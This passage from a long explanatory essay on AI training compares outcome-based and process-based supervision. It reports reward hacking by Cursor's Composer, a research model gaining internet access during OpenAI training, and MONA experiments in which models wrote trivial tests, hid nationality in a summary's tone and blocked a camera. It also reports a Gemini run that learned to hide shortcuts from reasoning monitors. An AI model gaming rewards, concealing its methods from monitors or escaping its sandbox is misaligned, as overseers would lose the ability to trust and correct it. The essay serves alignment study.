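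A comparison between versions showed modest gains. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent, and response time fell by 10.3 per cent. Cursor describes the signal as noisy and says progress requires large batches.

Two mistakes in the reward produced unwanted behaviour. In one case, Cursor had been discarding episodes in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. On tasks where Composer would probably fail, a real attempt risked a negative reward, while an invalid call carried no penalty. The model learned to avoid the penalty by making invalid calls. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.

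The other mistake was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer could avoid a penalty by asking the user a question instead of making a risky edit. Some questions are useful, but the reward never made it worth going back to editing, and the share of responses with edits fell. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward. Tab's reward also gives zero when Tab suggests nothing, but its designers chose the point at which suggesting nothing should score better than making a suggestion.

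Cursor's researchers argue that real users make such problems easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulator gets a higher score, while a user who needs working code will object. This is plausible for code that fails to run, but users object only to behaviour they dislike. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Its training had included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and many people like being agreed with.

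### Code that users write themselves

A rejected suggestion shows only that the model was wrong, but the code the user writes next shows what they wanted. In *Echo* (2026, unrelated to the ECHO method for training models on terminal output), Dong, Liang and colleagues describe using such code to train a completion model at Tencent, a Chinese technology company. More than 10,000 people at Tencent Cloud used the product each day, making an average of 273 requests each.

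When the model receives a request, the system records the code before and after the cursor, then tracks the gap between them until the user moves to another file or changes the surrounding code. Whatever the gap contains at that point is treated as the answer the model should have given. Another language model shortens it to the length of a sensible suggestion, and automatic checks remove faulty code, passwords, and examples that contain code when the model should have suggested nothing.

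The researchers trained a model with 6.7 billion weights on 50,000 of these examples, using the ordinary pretraining loss. Over five months of improvements to the system, the share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 per cent. Users outside the company accepted 25.01 per cent of suggestions from the earlier model and 37.55 per cent from the new one.

A model can raise its acceptance rate by making fewer suggestions, as Tab did. But the share of external users' code that came from the model also rose, from 36.05 to 40.58 per cent, so making fewer suggestions can't be the whole explanation. In a separate test on Python code, scores generally improved as the number of examples grew from 30,000 to 200,000.

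Corrections have an advantage over accept-or-reject verdicts partly because they carry more information. At an acceptance rate of 25.7 per cent, a verdict carries about 0.8 bits. A 20-token correction would carry 20 bits even if each token carried only one.

Echo works mostly by imitating people, although the researchers present it as a way to learn from experience in Silver and Sutton's sense. The loss depends only on the surrounding code and what the user left there, not on the model's own suggestion. If the model had suggested nothing and the user had typed the same lines, the training example would be the same. Echo's success therefore supports the claim that records of what people did can teach a model a great deal. These records are better than most public code because they come from the exact situations in which the model has to help.

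The system also learns from users' compromises. If a programmer in a hurry leaves in a quick fix, the system will treat it as the right answer. The researchers acknowledge that this problem will grow as the model improves, because the user's final version will less often be better than the model's.

### Robots

Physical trials are fewer than Cursor's and harder to repeat than trials on a software project. If a robot drops a cup, somebody has to put it back before the next attempt. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the robotics researcher Kyle Vedder calls reinforcement learning for robots the field's main unsolved problem.

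Robot models today learn largely by imitation, and developers have no equivalent of the internet to train them on. People can correct a robot's mistakes as it works and add the corrections to its training data, which then covers situations missing from the original demonstrations. Vedder thinks it is impractical to keep correcting a robot on every new task until it becomes reliable.

He expects developers to solve the problem by measuring the real world, building conventional simulations from the measurements, and training robots there before returning them to real work. This would make robotics repeatable in Patel's sense. Most of the trial and error would take place on a computer, with a final test in the real world. That test would matter a good deal, because a mistake in the simulated friction of a cup would affect every simulated attempt.

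### Searching the web during training

Alfour's example began with a model that searches the internet. The web is enormous and costs little to query, which makes it appealing for trial and error, but two attempts with the same search query can get different rewards for reasons unrelated to the model. A page that contained the answer during one attempt may change or disappear before the next, and sites may block automated visitors.

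A stored collection of pages removes that source of noise. Jin and colleagues trained models to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so the same query always searched the same text. However, a model trained this way never practises with new or changing information. A developer can also have a language model write the search results. This avoids search fees and lets the developer control how helpful the results are, but the results will contain any factual errors that model makes.

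Safety has become a stronger reason to keep training away from the live web. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (August 2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. OpenAI paused research-cluster runs that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet, then decided case by case which could resume.

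OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its safeguards. The safeguards made trials more expensive. Monitoring alone added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covered. The company wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

In October, OpenAI announced that its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training. Campbell (2026) links the decision to a series of incidents in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The models now use a stored version of the web, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*.

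OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, explains the company's new training arrangements and the reasons for them. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now runs frontier training without a live internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports.

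Access to the live web is particularly risky during reinforcement learning, because the model has to try actions it would not usually take, often in thousands of episodes at once, and it has not yet been through pre-release tests. A model that is good at breaking into computers could do damage that later updates to the model would not undo. In a stored copy of the web, the worst result of an unusual action is a bad score.

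A model can still use a stored copy of the web to practise the first half of Alfour's example, searching for teaching techniques and comparing what people have written about them. But the copy can't show how a child responds to the tenth technique. That result has to come from a simulated child, or from a real one after the model's release.

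## Rewarding results or judging steps in advance

Real results can take years to arrive, and some trials are too dangerous to run. A developer can avoid both problems by scoring what a model proposes to do before anyone does it. Steven Byrnes gives the example of a model that is designing an aircraft and proposes to email the bolt supplier, asking at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. (Tempering is a heat treatment that makes steel less brittle.)

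Under **outcome-based supervision**, the model sends the email, and the developer waits for the result and bases the reward on it. Most of the reinforcement learning described so far works this way. Under **process-based supervision**, an overseer reads the proposal before the email goes out and scores it by how useful it looks.

The two methods also differ in which steps a score can affect. In Williams's rule for long episodes, all the steps share one reward *R*:

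Δ*w* = *η* × (*R* − *b*) × Σ ∂ log *p*ₜ/∂*w*

Here *p*ₜ is the probability the model gave to what it did at step *t*. If the aircraft turns out well, the email gets credit along with everything else. In the strict form of process-based supervision, each step has its own score *r*ₜ and its own baseline *b*ₜ:

Δ*w* = *η* × Σ (*r*ₜ − *b*ₜ) × ∂ log *p*ₜ/∂*w*

Training multiplies the email's slope only by its own score, so nothing that happens after the model sends it can change the email's credit.

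The supplier's reply still goes into the model's context. If the reply shows that the bolts are too soft, the model may propose a different bolt, and the overseer then scores that proposal. Events in the world therefore affect which situations the model practises in, but they don't determine the scores for its actions. If a certain kind of email reliably gets useful answers, training can reinforce it only through the overseer's judgement.

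Judging each step of a 50-step episode as pass or fail provides up to 50 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a single verdict at the end. But those bits reflect the overseer's opinion of the steps, so they are useful only if the overseer judges well.

Stuhlmüller and Byun argue for this approach in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), written for Ought, an organisation that worked on AI for tasks such as reviewing scientific literature. They point out that decisions with effects over decades provide few or no results to train on. People handle some tasks that lack past results by relying on a sound method. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, although nobody had launched one before.

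Many systems could combine the two approaches. Ought describes a business adviser that copies decisions people judged sensible in advance and uses a prediction of long-term profit only to choose among options that look equally good.

### Early tests in mathematics

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the approaches on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, using a model with 70 billion weights. One version trained on its own solutions that had reached the right answer, and another imitated solutions written by people. They gave wrong answers about equally often, on 23.5 per cent of problems for the first and 22.3 per cent for the second. But when the answer was right, human raters found a mistake in the reasoning 19.8 per cent of the time for the first version and 11.4 per cent for the second.

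One problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The version trained on answers wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are "2 days in a day", then multiplied 6 by 2 and got 12, which is correct. An answer-only reward treats this as a perfect solution. (The raters often disagreed. The 19.8 per cent would be 7.9 if a mistake counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7 if one rater was enough.)

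Uesato and colleagues also trained separate models to score solutions. One learned only from whether solutions had reached the right answer, but its scores matched people's judgements of individual steps more often (85 per cent of the time) than they matched the actual outcomes (77 per cent). Recognising a bad step is probably easier for a model than working out the answer. Using this model's scores as the reward, instead of the answer check, cut the rate of faulty reasoning from 12.4 to 5.5 per cent.

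In mathematics, correct answers and sound reasoning go together unusually often, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. Uesato and colleagues warned that this may not hold in other areas. For example, manipulating customers can raise their satisfaction ratings.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems and far more human labelling. People judged about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. Scoring models then picked the best of 1,860 attempts at each test problem. The scorer trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of problems, and the one trained on final answers did so for 72.4 per cent. Taking the most common answer was right for 69.6 per cent. The two scorers had learned from different sets of solutions, but the scorer trained on steps also did better in a smaller comparison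 where both learned from the same solutions.

Lightman and colleagues tested how well the scorers choose among solutions, but didn't use the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) nevertheless described the result as a "negative alignment tax", meaning the safer method also performed better. The company added that nobody knew whether this would hold outside mathematics.

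The best-known reasoning models since then, such as R1-Zero, have mostly learned from results. One likely reason is cost, since a program can check millions of final answers for almost nothing, whereas Lightman and colleagues had to pay people to read solutions line by line. Ought had expected developers to face pressure to train on results, because once they can measure a result, training the whole system on it nearly always improves the score.

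### What outcome rewards can teach by mistake

**Reward hacking** is when a model scores well in a way the reward's designers didn't intend, as Composer did with its invalid tool calls. Developers usually correct the reward, as Cursor did, but someone has to notice the hacking first.

Suppose the aircraft model tries two versions of its email. One asks an honest question and gets a reply half the time. The other falsely says a safety inspector needs the figure by this evening, and it always gets a reply. If the reward is 1 for a reply and 0 for silence, the honest email averages 0.5 and the false one averages 1, so training favours lying to suppliers.

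An overseer who reads the drafts in advance may spot the lie and give it a low score. But process-based supervision offers some protection even if the overseer misses it. If both drafts look equally sensible, they get the same score, so training doesn't make the lie more likely just because it would work. Training favours the lie only if it makes the draft look better to the overseer.

In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) discusses process-based supervision as one of several precautions for an imaginary company about to build extremely powerful AI. He worries that a model might, for instance, tamper with the software used to test its code. If the tampering raises the model's score, training will reinforce the habit of looking for things its supervisors won't notice.

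Karnofsky credited the idea mainly to Christiano. Christiano sketched a similar scheme for Alfour, in which the overseer judges a random sample of the planning model's decisions.

Byrnes needed a comment thread of 7,000 words with Karnofsky to work out what the proposal involved. As he came to understand it, training repeats this cycle:

1. The model thinks about what to do next, with no access to the internet or to people. It may use a stored copy of the web, and its thinking may be long and impossible to follow.
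2. It proposes one step in the outside world, such as sending an email.
3. For a small share of proposals, an overseer stops to judge the step before anyone carries it out. The score changes the weights only through what the model did since its previous step.
4. The step goes ahead, and the model sees what happens.

Despite the name, the overseer doesn't have to understand how the model arrived at its proposal. But the training signal must never depend on what happens when the model acts on the world. A model might gain a little money or influence by improper means, do better at its task as a result, and go unnoticed. Outcome-based training would reinforce this, and the model could become bolder and more skilful at it over many rounds. Byrnes agrees that the cycle above prevents this.

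He considered whether a model might partly escape its restricted environment, score better as a result, and learn to do it again. He thought this was far-fetched, or at least easy to prevent with ordinary computer security. That now looks overconfident, since a research model at OpenAI has gained limited internet access.

Training on an overseer's approval also teaches a model to write proposals that look better than they are. Its explanations could gradually become manipulative, or false where the overseer can't check them. Karnofsky answers that this habit is much less dangerous than a habit of seizing resources, and Byrnes is inclined to agree.

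They disagree more about what preferences the model will develop. When a model thinks privately at length, training rewards planning, inventing new strategies and predicting the overseer. Byrnes expects a capable model trained this way to develop preferences about the future beyond its next step, because the overseer's verdicts depend partly on what is likely to happen later. Such a model might behave well until it found a chance to act on those preferences, when a low score would come too late. Karnofsky thinks this is possible, but noticeably less likely than trouble from rewarding results.

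### What an overseer can't reward

Byrnes's main objection is that the method could make a powerful model almost useless. He imagines an employee who believes, every time they write an email, that the world will end when they press Send. Their boss will then judge whether sending it seemed like a good idea. The employee has no reason to care whether the recipient reads the email or whether the project succeeds. Even lazy or selfish employees have a reason to care, since they expect to deal with the consequences next week.

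An overseer would therefore have to supply all the concern for the project, and Byrnes doubts that one could. The email asking about tempering may be exactly what the aircraft design needs, but an overseer who sees only that email can't tell. To steer the training, the overseer would have to pick it out from a thousand or a million similar emails as the one that moves the design forward, not just confirm that it is reasonable. That requires the understanding the model has built up over the whole project, and in the extreme case the overseer would have to redo much of the work.

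A second difficulty is judging steps that are useful because they resolve the model's own uncertainty. Byrnes imagines a model working on laser sensors for cars that proposes to buy a $225 safety standard because it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit. The overseer can judge whether a person would be unsure, but not whether the model is. A model that already knew the answer might propose the same purchase because careful-looking steps score well. An experiment's value depends mostly on what the experimenter doesn't yet know, so this weakness affects the choice of which trials to run.

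The overseer also can't reward a good step whose merit it doesn't understand, so it would have given a low score to a move like AlphaGo's move 37. Silver and Sutton make the same objection when they describe an "impenetrable ceiling."

Byrnes calls the potential downside infinite for AI at the level where safety matters most, though he thought it might be zero or even negative for models at the time. He also warns that his argument assumes future AI will learn mainly by reinforcement, roughly as a brain does during life, and might not apply to language models.

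That assumption matters a lot. A pretrained model has learned from the writing of engineers who cared whether their aircraft flew, and it may keep track of a project because they did, without being rewarded for it. Process-based supervision would then only need to favour sensible steps among those the model already tends to propose. The method gives up little if the strong version of Christiano's claim is right and most skill comes from records, but if Silver and Sutton are right, it removes the model's only source of skills that people lack.

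The overseer could also ask the model to explain its proposal, which would supply some of the missing context. But an overseer who relies on the model's explanations is easier to mislead.

### Testing the idea with MONA

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this approach at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Each step's score is its immediate reward plus an approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. Training ignores what happens after the step, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would also add the rewards from all later steps.

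A model trained with MONA can still learn from results that arrive within a step, such as whether a program passes its tests. How much it can learn from real-world results depends on how long the developers make each step. If the step that began with the email ended only when the supplier replied, the reply could affect the score.

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a small programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The overseer, a fixed copy of the same model, checked that each test was valid and correct but did not check how much of the problem the tests covered. The program's reward depended on how many of the tests it passed, and this reward counted ten times as much as the reward for the tests.

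Suppose thorough tests and trivial ones both earn the full 0.1 for correctness. A program written for the thorough tests passes 60 per cent of them and earns 0.6, while a program written for the trivial tests passes them all and earns 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the thorough tests with 0.7 and the trivial tests with 1.1, so it teaches the model to write trivial tests. MONA credits both with 0.1, so it doesn't teach the model to prefer either.

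In the experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but very simple tests, and its reward rose while its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the model earned less reward but wrote better programs. Both versions used the same scores, and nobody had to detect the cheating. However, the setting was rather artificial, because to leave room for improvement the researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions.

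In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text alone whether to grant the loan. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers designed the synthetic data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than was possible without using the nationality, but the monitor almost never caught it doing so. The tone of its summaries conveyed the information. One Welsh teacher earned $355 a year more than she spent, and the model described her finances favourably. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the model wrote that she had "very little disposable income". With MONA, changing the nationality made almost no difference, and the model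 scored about as high as was possible without using it.

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a simple grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent is supposed to push in one box, which a camera then detects, ending the game. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push in both and collect the reward twice. Agents that looked only one step ahead, guided by the overseer's approval, did the task properly, but agents trained to look far enough ahead learned to block the camera. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, agents had to look further ahead to do well, but there was usually still a range of distances at which they did the task without cheating.

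The perfect approval in the grid came from a policy that already did the task as intended. The experiment therefore shows that an agent trained with MONA can learn from good judgement without learning the hack, but it doesn't test Byrnes's worry about overseers who lack good judgement.

Farquhar and colleagues give a partial answer with a proof. Suppose the approval for a proposed step equals the total reward an expert would collect by taking over after it. An agent that always picks the best-scoring step will then do at least as well as the expert, because each choice is at least as good as the expert's own. A model trained with MONA can therefore outperform the person it learns from. But the proof requires exact approvals, and the agent looks only one step beyond the expert's judgement. The researchers accept that a move like AlphaGo's would be difficult or impossible to learn this way.

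### A later test with a learned overseer

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the perfect approval with the judgement of simple models trained on examples to tell intended behaviour from hacking. The first two rows in the table come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released for a version with a neural network, and the third comes from Heath's own experiment. The figures are percentages of attempts.

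| Training | Hacked the reward | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5 | 7.7 |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0 | 11.9 |

The last row looks like the poor performance that Byrnes predicted, but it is weak evidence because Heath trained that agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original runs. The zero hacking rate isn't reassuring either, since an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack. Heath's runs don't show whether longer training would make the agent competent or bring the hacking back.

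### Letting the overseer see the results

An obvious remedy for an overseer's poor foresight is to let it see what happens before it sets the score. Farquhar and colleagues tried a cautious version of this with the loan applications. They had a frozen copy of the model read each summary and make the decision, then used the result of that decision as the summary's approval score. The model in training could no longer coordinate with its own later steps, but it soon learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries because the frozen copy responded to tone.

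They describe a range of ways to set the approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

1. The overseer asks whether the step would help the overseer finish the task.
2. It predicts how useful the step will be if the model continues.
3. It hands the prediction to someone more capable, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on the result.
4. It finishes the task itself, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result.
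5. It lets the model finish the task in a simulator.
6. It lets the model finish the task in reality, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

Even the prediction market can fail to stop a hack. Traders might notice that a loan summary hints at nationality, expect it to lead to a profitable decision and bid up its price. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the price was high.

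This makes it hard to get the benefits of real trials without the danger. When a result raises the score of a step that the overseer didn't understand, the training signal is the same whether the step is a discovery or a hack. If no overseer had believed in paper folding, the model would still learn it from the results, and it would learn to lie to the bolt supplier in the same way. An overseer that studied past results could learn to tell discoveries from hacks in advance, if it can learn what the model has learned.

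Farquhar and colleagues thought the systems of early 2025 could do only limited harm, so they advised developers to watch for reward hacking and correct it. They recommended MONA only for models whose hacks nobody could reliably detect or undo. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 suggest that developers can no longer assume the harm will be limited.

MONA also does not prevent reward hacking that takes only one step, such as flattering a user or, in the programming experiment, writing a program that lists the expected answer to each test. The method works best when developers can make each step small enough to judge accurately, but it is unclear how small the steps would have to be for a model far more capable than its overseer.

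### Penalising what a model writes

Many developers would like to keep the strong signal from results and add a check on the model's methods. Farquhar and colleagues explain why this can backfire. Suppose a model rewarded for profit starts sending emails that carry ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. The developers add a penalty whenever a scanner detects the malicious code. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up the scheme, or by compressing the code so that the scanner misses it. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours compression because it keeps the profit.

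Google came across a real case by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning, which developers often read to find out whether a model is cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

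Over the course of the run, signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, while words associated with hacking appeared 61 per cent less often in its reasoning. Anyone judging the training by the reasoning alone would have thought it a success. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. If the total number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs in the solutions, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 = 4.1).

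In a similar run where the penalty could not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This comparison makes the Google result better evidence that penalties train models to conceal information than the loan experiment is. Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of their monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid the information. The model was probably already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

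Google's run was small and didn't contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger runs. Google cites the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Developers who follow this policy can still read the reasoning for signs of cheating, but they can't base the reward on what they find.

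## Whether overseers can acquire the techniques a model learns

An overseer who knows less than the model about what works will have trouble telling a discovery from a hack. Alfour put this to Christiano in a thought experiment where people and a supervising model can judge plans up to a day ahead. The planning model learns not to propose plans that go wrong within a day. It then gains the ability to plan years ahead and proposes a bad plan that would take years to go wrong. The overseers approve it because they can't judge plans that far ahead.

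Christiano said the "magic" was in the step where the planning model gains its new ability. The model wouldn't have practised on plans lasting years, so it must have acquired the ability another way, perhaps through deductive reasoning or a method of predicting a few steps ahead that also works for many. Christiano expected the same mechanism could improve the supervising model, and asked for an example in which it couldn't.

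Alfour gave the example of a planning model that searches the internet and tries ten teaching techniques. This model seems to have an advantage over the supervising model because it tries the techniques itself. Alfour asked whether the supervising model would also "just go online and try things."

### One network with two outputs

Christiano answered that it wouldn't need to, because the two models could share almost everything. In the simplest version of his scheme, a single network takes in each episode and does most of the calculation. It has two output stages, called heads. The planning head proposes actions, and the supervising head answers people's questions about the effects of those actions.

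Training would go roughly like this:

1. The planning head proposes an action, such as trying paper folding with a child.
2. A person asks the supervising head what is likely to happen and uses its answers to set the planning head's reward.
3. If the action goes ahead, its result enters the context of both heads.
4. The person questions the supervising head further, compares its answers with other possible answers, and scores them for accuracy.
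5. Gradient descent adjusts the shared weights to improve both scores.

(Christiano usually had process-based supervision in mind, but he didn't think the choice mattered for this argument.)

In Alfour's example, both heads would therefore learn from the nine failures and the success. The planning head would learn to try paper folding sooner. The supervising head would learn to answer questions such as "Will this child follow an explanation that uses pizza slices?"

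Alfour asked why the supervising head's confidence would be accurate, and Christiano replied that gradient descent would correct it. Suppose the head assigns a 90 per cent probability to an explanation working, but such explanations work 70 per cent of the time. With the usual loss of −log *p*, its average loss is 0.76. If it assigns 70 per cent instead, the loss falls to 0.61, so training lowers its confidence. This works when somebody records whether the explanations worked and bases the loss on that record.

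Christiano didn't expect either head to reliably predict which plans would earn a high reward, since that depends on complicated facts about the world. He wanted the supervising head's answers to be at least as correct as the planning head's implicit beliefs, meaning whatever information in the network shapes that head's plans.

This answers Alfour's question about access, because the supervising head can draw on every result available to the planning head. It may not use them, though, and Christiano said his own research focused on cases in which the planning side has implicitly learned something that the supervising side doesn't use to answer questions. For the same reason, he wanted to train the shared weights for both jobs from the start rather than train a planner and add a language model on top.

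### Whether training favours honest answers

Christiano also argued that the supervising head would use what the planning head had learned. The supervising head could report the planning head's implicit beliefs, because that information is already in the network. Gradient descent would therefore settle on another way of answering only if that way had an even lower loss.

The argument assumes that gradient descent can find the honest way of answering. But gradient descent doesn't always reach the lowest loss, and translating a network's internal activity into plain answers may be difficult. A more serious problem is that another way of answering may have a lower loss without being more accurate, because the people who set the loss make mistakes.

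Christiano, Cotra and Xu described this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a year before the conversation with Alfour. They imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will record. A planning program uses the model's predictions to find actions that lead to good-looking recordings, and some of those actions involve tampering with the cameras. They point out that the model then "knows" that somebody has tampered with the camera, although the recording doesn't show it. They ask how developers could train the model to report such facts.

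The same thing could happen in tutoring if the planning head learns that children do best on Friday's test when they memorize the answers on Thursday. A person sees a child's perfect test paper and asks the supervising head whether the child understands fractions. If the supervising head is a **direct translator**, it outputs what the network has inferred, which is that the child has only memorized the answers. If it is a **human simulator**, it predicts what the person would conclude from the test paper and answers yes.

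Suppose the supervising head trains on 1,000 questions, and the human judges are wrong about 20 of them. The direct translator contradicts the judges on those 20, so 980 of its answers are marked correct, while the human simulator gets all 1,000. Gradient descent could produce an honest reporter, as Christiano argued, but the human simulator has a lower loss.

Developers could train only on questions that the judges are sure to get right. The direct translator and the human simulator would then both score 1,000, so the loss couldn't distinguish them. The result of training would depend on which was simpler or easier to reach by small steps. The two would give different answers later, when somebody asked a question too hard for people to judge.

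The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to make training more likely to produce the direct translator. Its *ELK prize results* discusses the idea of favouring answers that change when the network's internal state changes. The objection is that the supervising head could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person might think possible from the recording, and describe that. Its answers would vary with the internal state without reporting what the state means. If simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating honestly, this trick is simpler and faster too.

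Translating what a network knows honestly into human terms is hardest when the network represents the world very differently from how people do. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, calls mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's the core difficulty.

Christiano's argument is therefore strongest for techniques whose effects people can check. For example, a developer can give the child a new problem a week later, and the answer will usually show whether the child learned fractions or memorized a test. The argument is much weaker for effects that people can't observe or that they misread.

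Christiano's scheme has a partial defence, because the supervising head helps the judges. If the head is already fairly honest, it can point out some of the judges' mistakes, which reduces the advantage of simulating the judges. But it will confirm their mistakes if it has already become a human simulator.

### Knowledge without explicit reasons

An overseer could instead be a large group that reasons in explicit steps. Christiano had proposed an idealized version called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person answers a question with help from copies of themselves, and each copy can consult further copies. The hope was that such a group could know everything an AI system knows.

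Alex Zhu doubted that overseers could acquire the techniques a model learns. He gave the example of an AI theorem prover that reasons like Srinivasa Ramanujan, a mathematician famous for sudden insights. Zhu thought explicit steps were enough to check Ramanujan's results, since later mathematicians have verified most of them. But he saw no reason to think explicit steps could reproduce the intuitions behind the results.

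A commenter guessed that the group would have to reverse-engineer the prover, work out why its methods succeed, and then reason in the same way. The effort this takes might grow much faster than the prover's own workload. If it grew with the square of the workload, for instance, a prover that did 100 times as much work would need 10,000 times as much oversight.

The same commenter also argued that overseers who understand everything a model does and correct it with gradient descent are in effect programming it by hand, one small correction at a time. Developers who don't insist on understanding their models would, in the commenter's view, probably make faster progress. This argument concerns how much such oversight would slow development, and it leaves open whether the oversight is possible.

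Another participant replied that the group may use an intuition because it works. If the prover's guesses keep turning out to be provable, it is reasonable to rely on the next guess. The difficulty begins when the same intuitions also lead to guesses nobody can check.

Bayes' rule shows why a good record doesn't remove this difficulty. Compare the hypothesis that the prover's statements are always true (*A*) with the hypothesis that they are true only where people can check them (*B*). Each predicts with certainty that every checked statement will be true, so after *n* successful checks

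P(*A*) / P(*B*) = (prior odds) × 1ⁿ / 1ⁿ = prior odds

A thousand verified theorems therefore do not change the odds between the two hypotheses. One participant worried that *B* could end up with a probability of nearly 50 per cent. The overseers would need another reason to prefer *A*, such as its simplicity or evidence about how the prover works. They would need it most if the prover was telling the truth only to earn trust it could exploit later.

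Ramanujan may be a poor example of knowledge without explicit reasons. The mathematician Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, believed that Ramanujan had worked out every step. Ramanujan famously told a visitor that 1,729 is the smallest number expressible as the sum of two cubes in two different ways, but he had apparently thought about the number beforehand. Zhu's question is still worth asking about a neural network, which may never have written down its reasons.

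Proofs are also easier to oversee than most discoveries. A computer can check a formal proof step by step, no matter how the prover found it. No such check exists for a claim that an unusual way of teaching fractions will help a child with algebra five years later.

### When tools take over part of the thinking

After Christiano explained the two heads, Alfour raised another objection. The system that predicts, acts and learns might gradually grow beyond the network to include its notes, programs and other tools, and the network's own implicit beliefs would become "not that big of a deal". The network might not notice the change.

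Suppose the tutoring model writes a program that chooses an explanation for each child using the results of 10,000 earlier lessons. The program works well, but it has stopped offering help to the slowest children because withholding it raises the average score. Neither head has any information about this, so if someone asks the supervising head what the program is doing to those children, the most honest answer it can give is "I don't know."

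Christiano considered a simpler case, in which the planning model writes a successor that takes over its job. He hoped that the planning model would try to align its successor, much as people try to align the planning model. Overseers would already be scoring the planning model's plans by their expected consequences, including those for alignment. The planning model might still fail because the problem was too hard.

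He called the general objection "buck-passing". If an AI is hard to align only because it will build another AI that is hard to align, somebody still has to explain what makes the second one hard. He compared Alfour's worry to that of people before the invention of writing who feared that it would change human values. In his view, they should have tried to leave later generations in a good position but not worried much about solving the problem themselves, because later generations would have a long time to deal with it.

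Alfour replied that AI systems learn and interact with their surroundings far faster than people. Christiano said that speed affects "both sides of the ledger", because faster systems would also improve sooner at solving the problem. He said Alfour would have to show that AI systems will change quickly in ways they are trying to avoid, without getting similarly better at preventing it. Alfour agreed that he needed this argument, but the two were short of time and moved on.

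Alfour had said earlier that he expected people to be better than the planning model at judging alignment, unless training explicitly improved the model's judgement. Christiano asked why training wouldn't do that. If AI systems spend 10 per cent of their time on alignment, he said, alignment is 10 per cent of what training improves. Alfour replied that the order of the tasks matters, and that he didn't know how to get a model to work on alignment before it became dangerous. Christiano did not respond to the point about order.

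In response to Alfour's wider objection about tools, Christiano broadly agreed that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, doesn't help with the risks Alfour was describing. He also accepted that a model with a workspace could end up disempowering everyone "without having any kind of internal representation of that fact". The supervising head can reveal only what the network represents, so in such cases overseers have to examine the tools directly.

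### Overseers with the same weights

Some evidence on sharing weights comes from activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about a network's internal activity in words. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues, who started with small models of about a billion weights, some fixated on Italian food and others on military submarines. The researchers then used LoRA to train oracles on top of these models, leaving the models' own weights unchanged.

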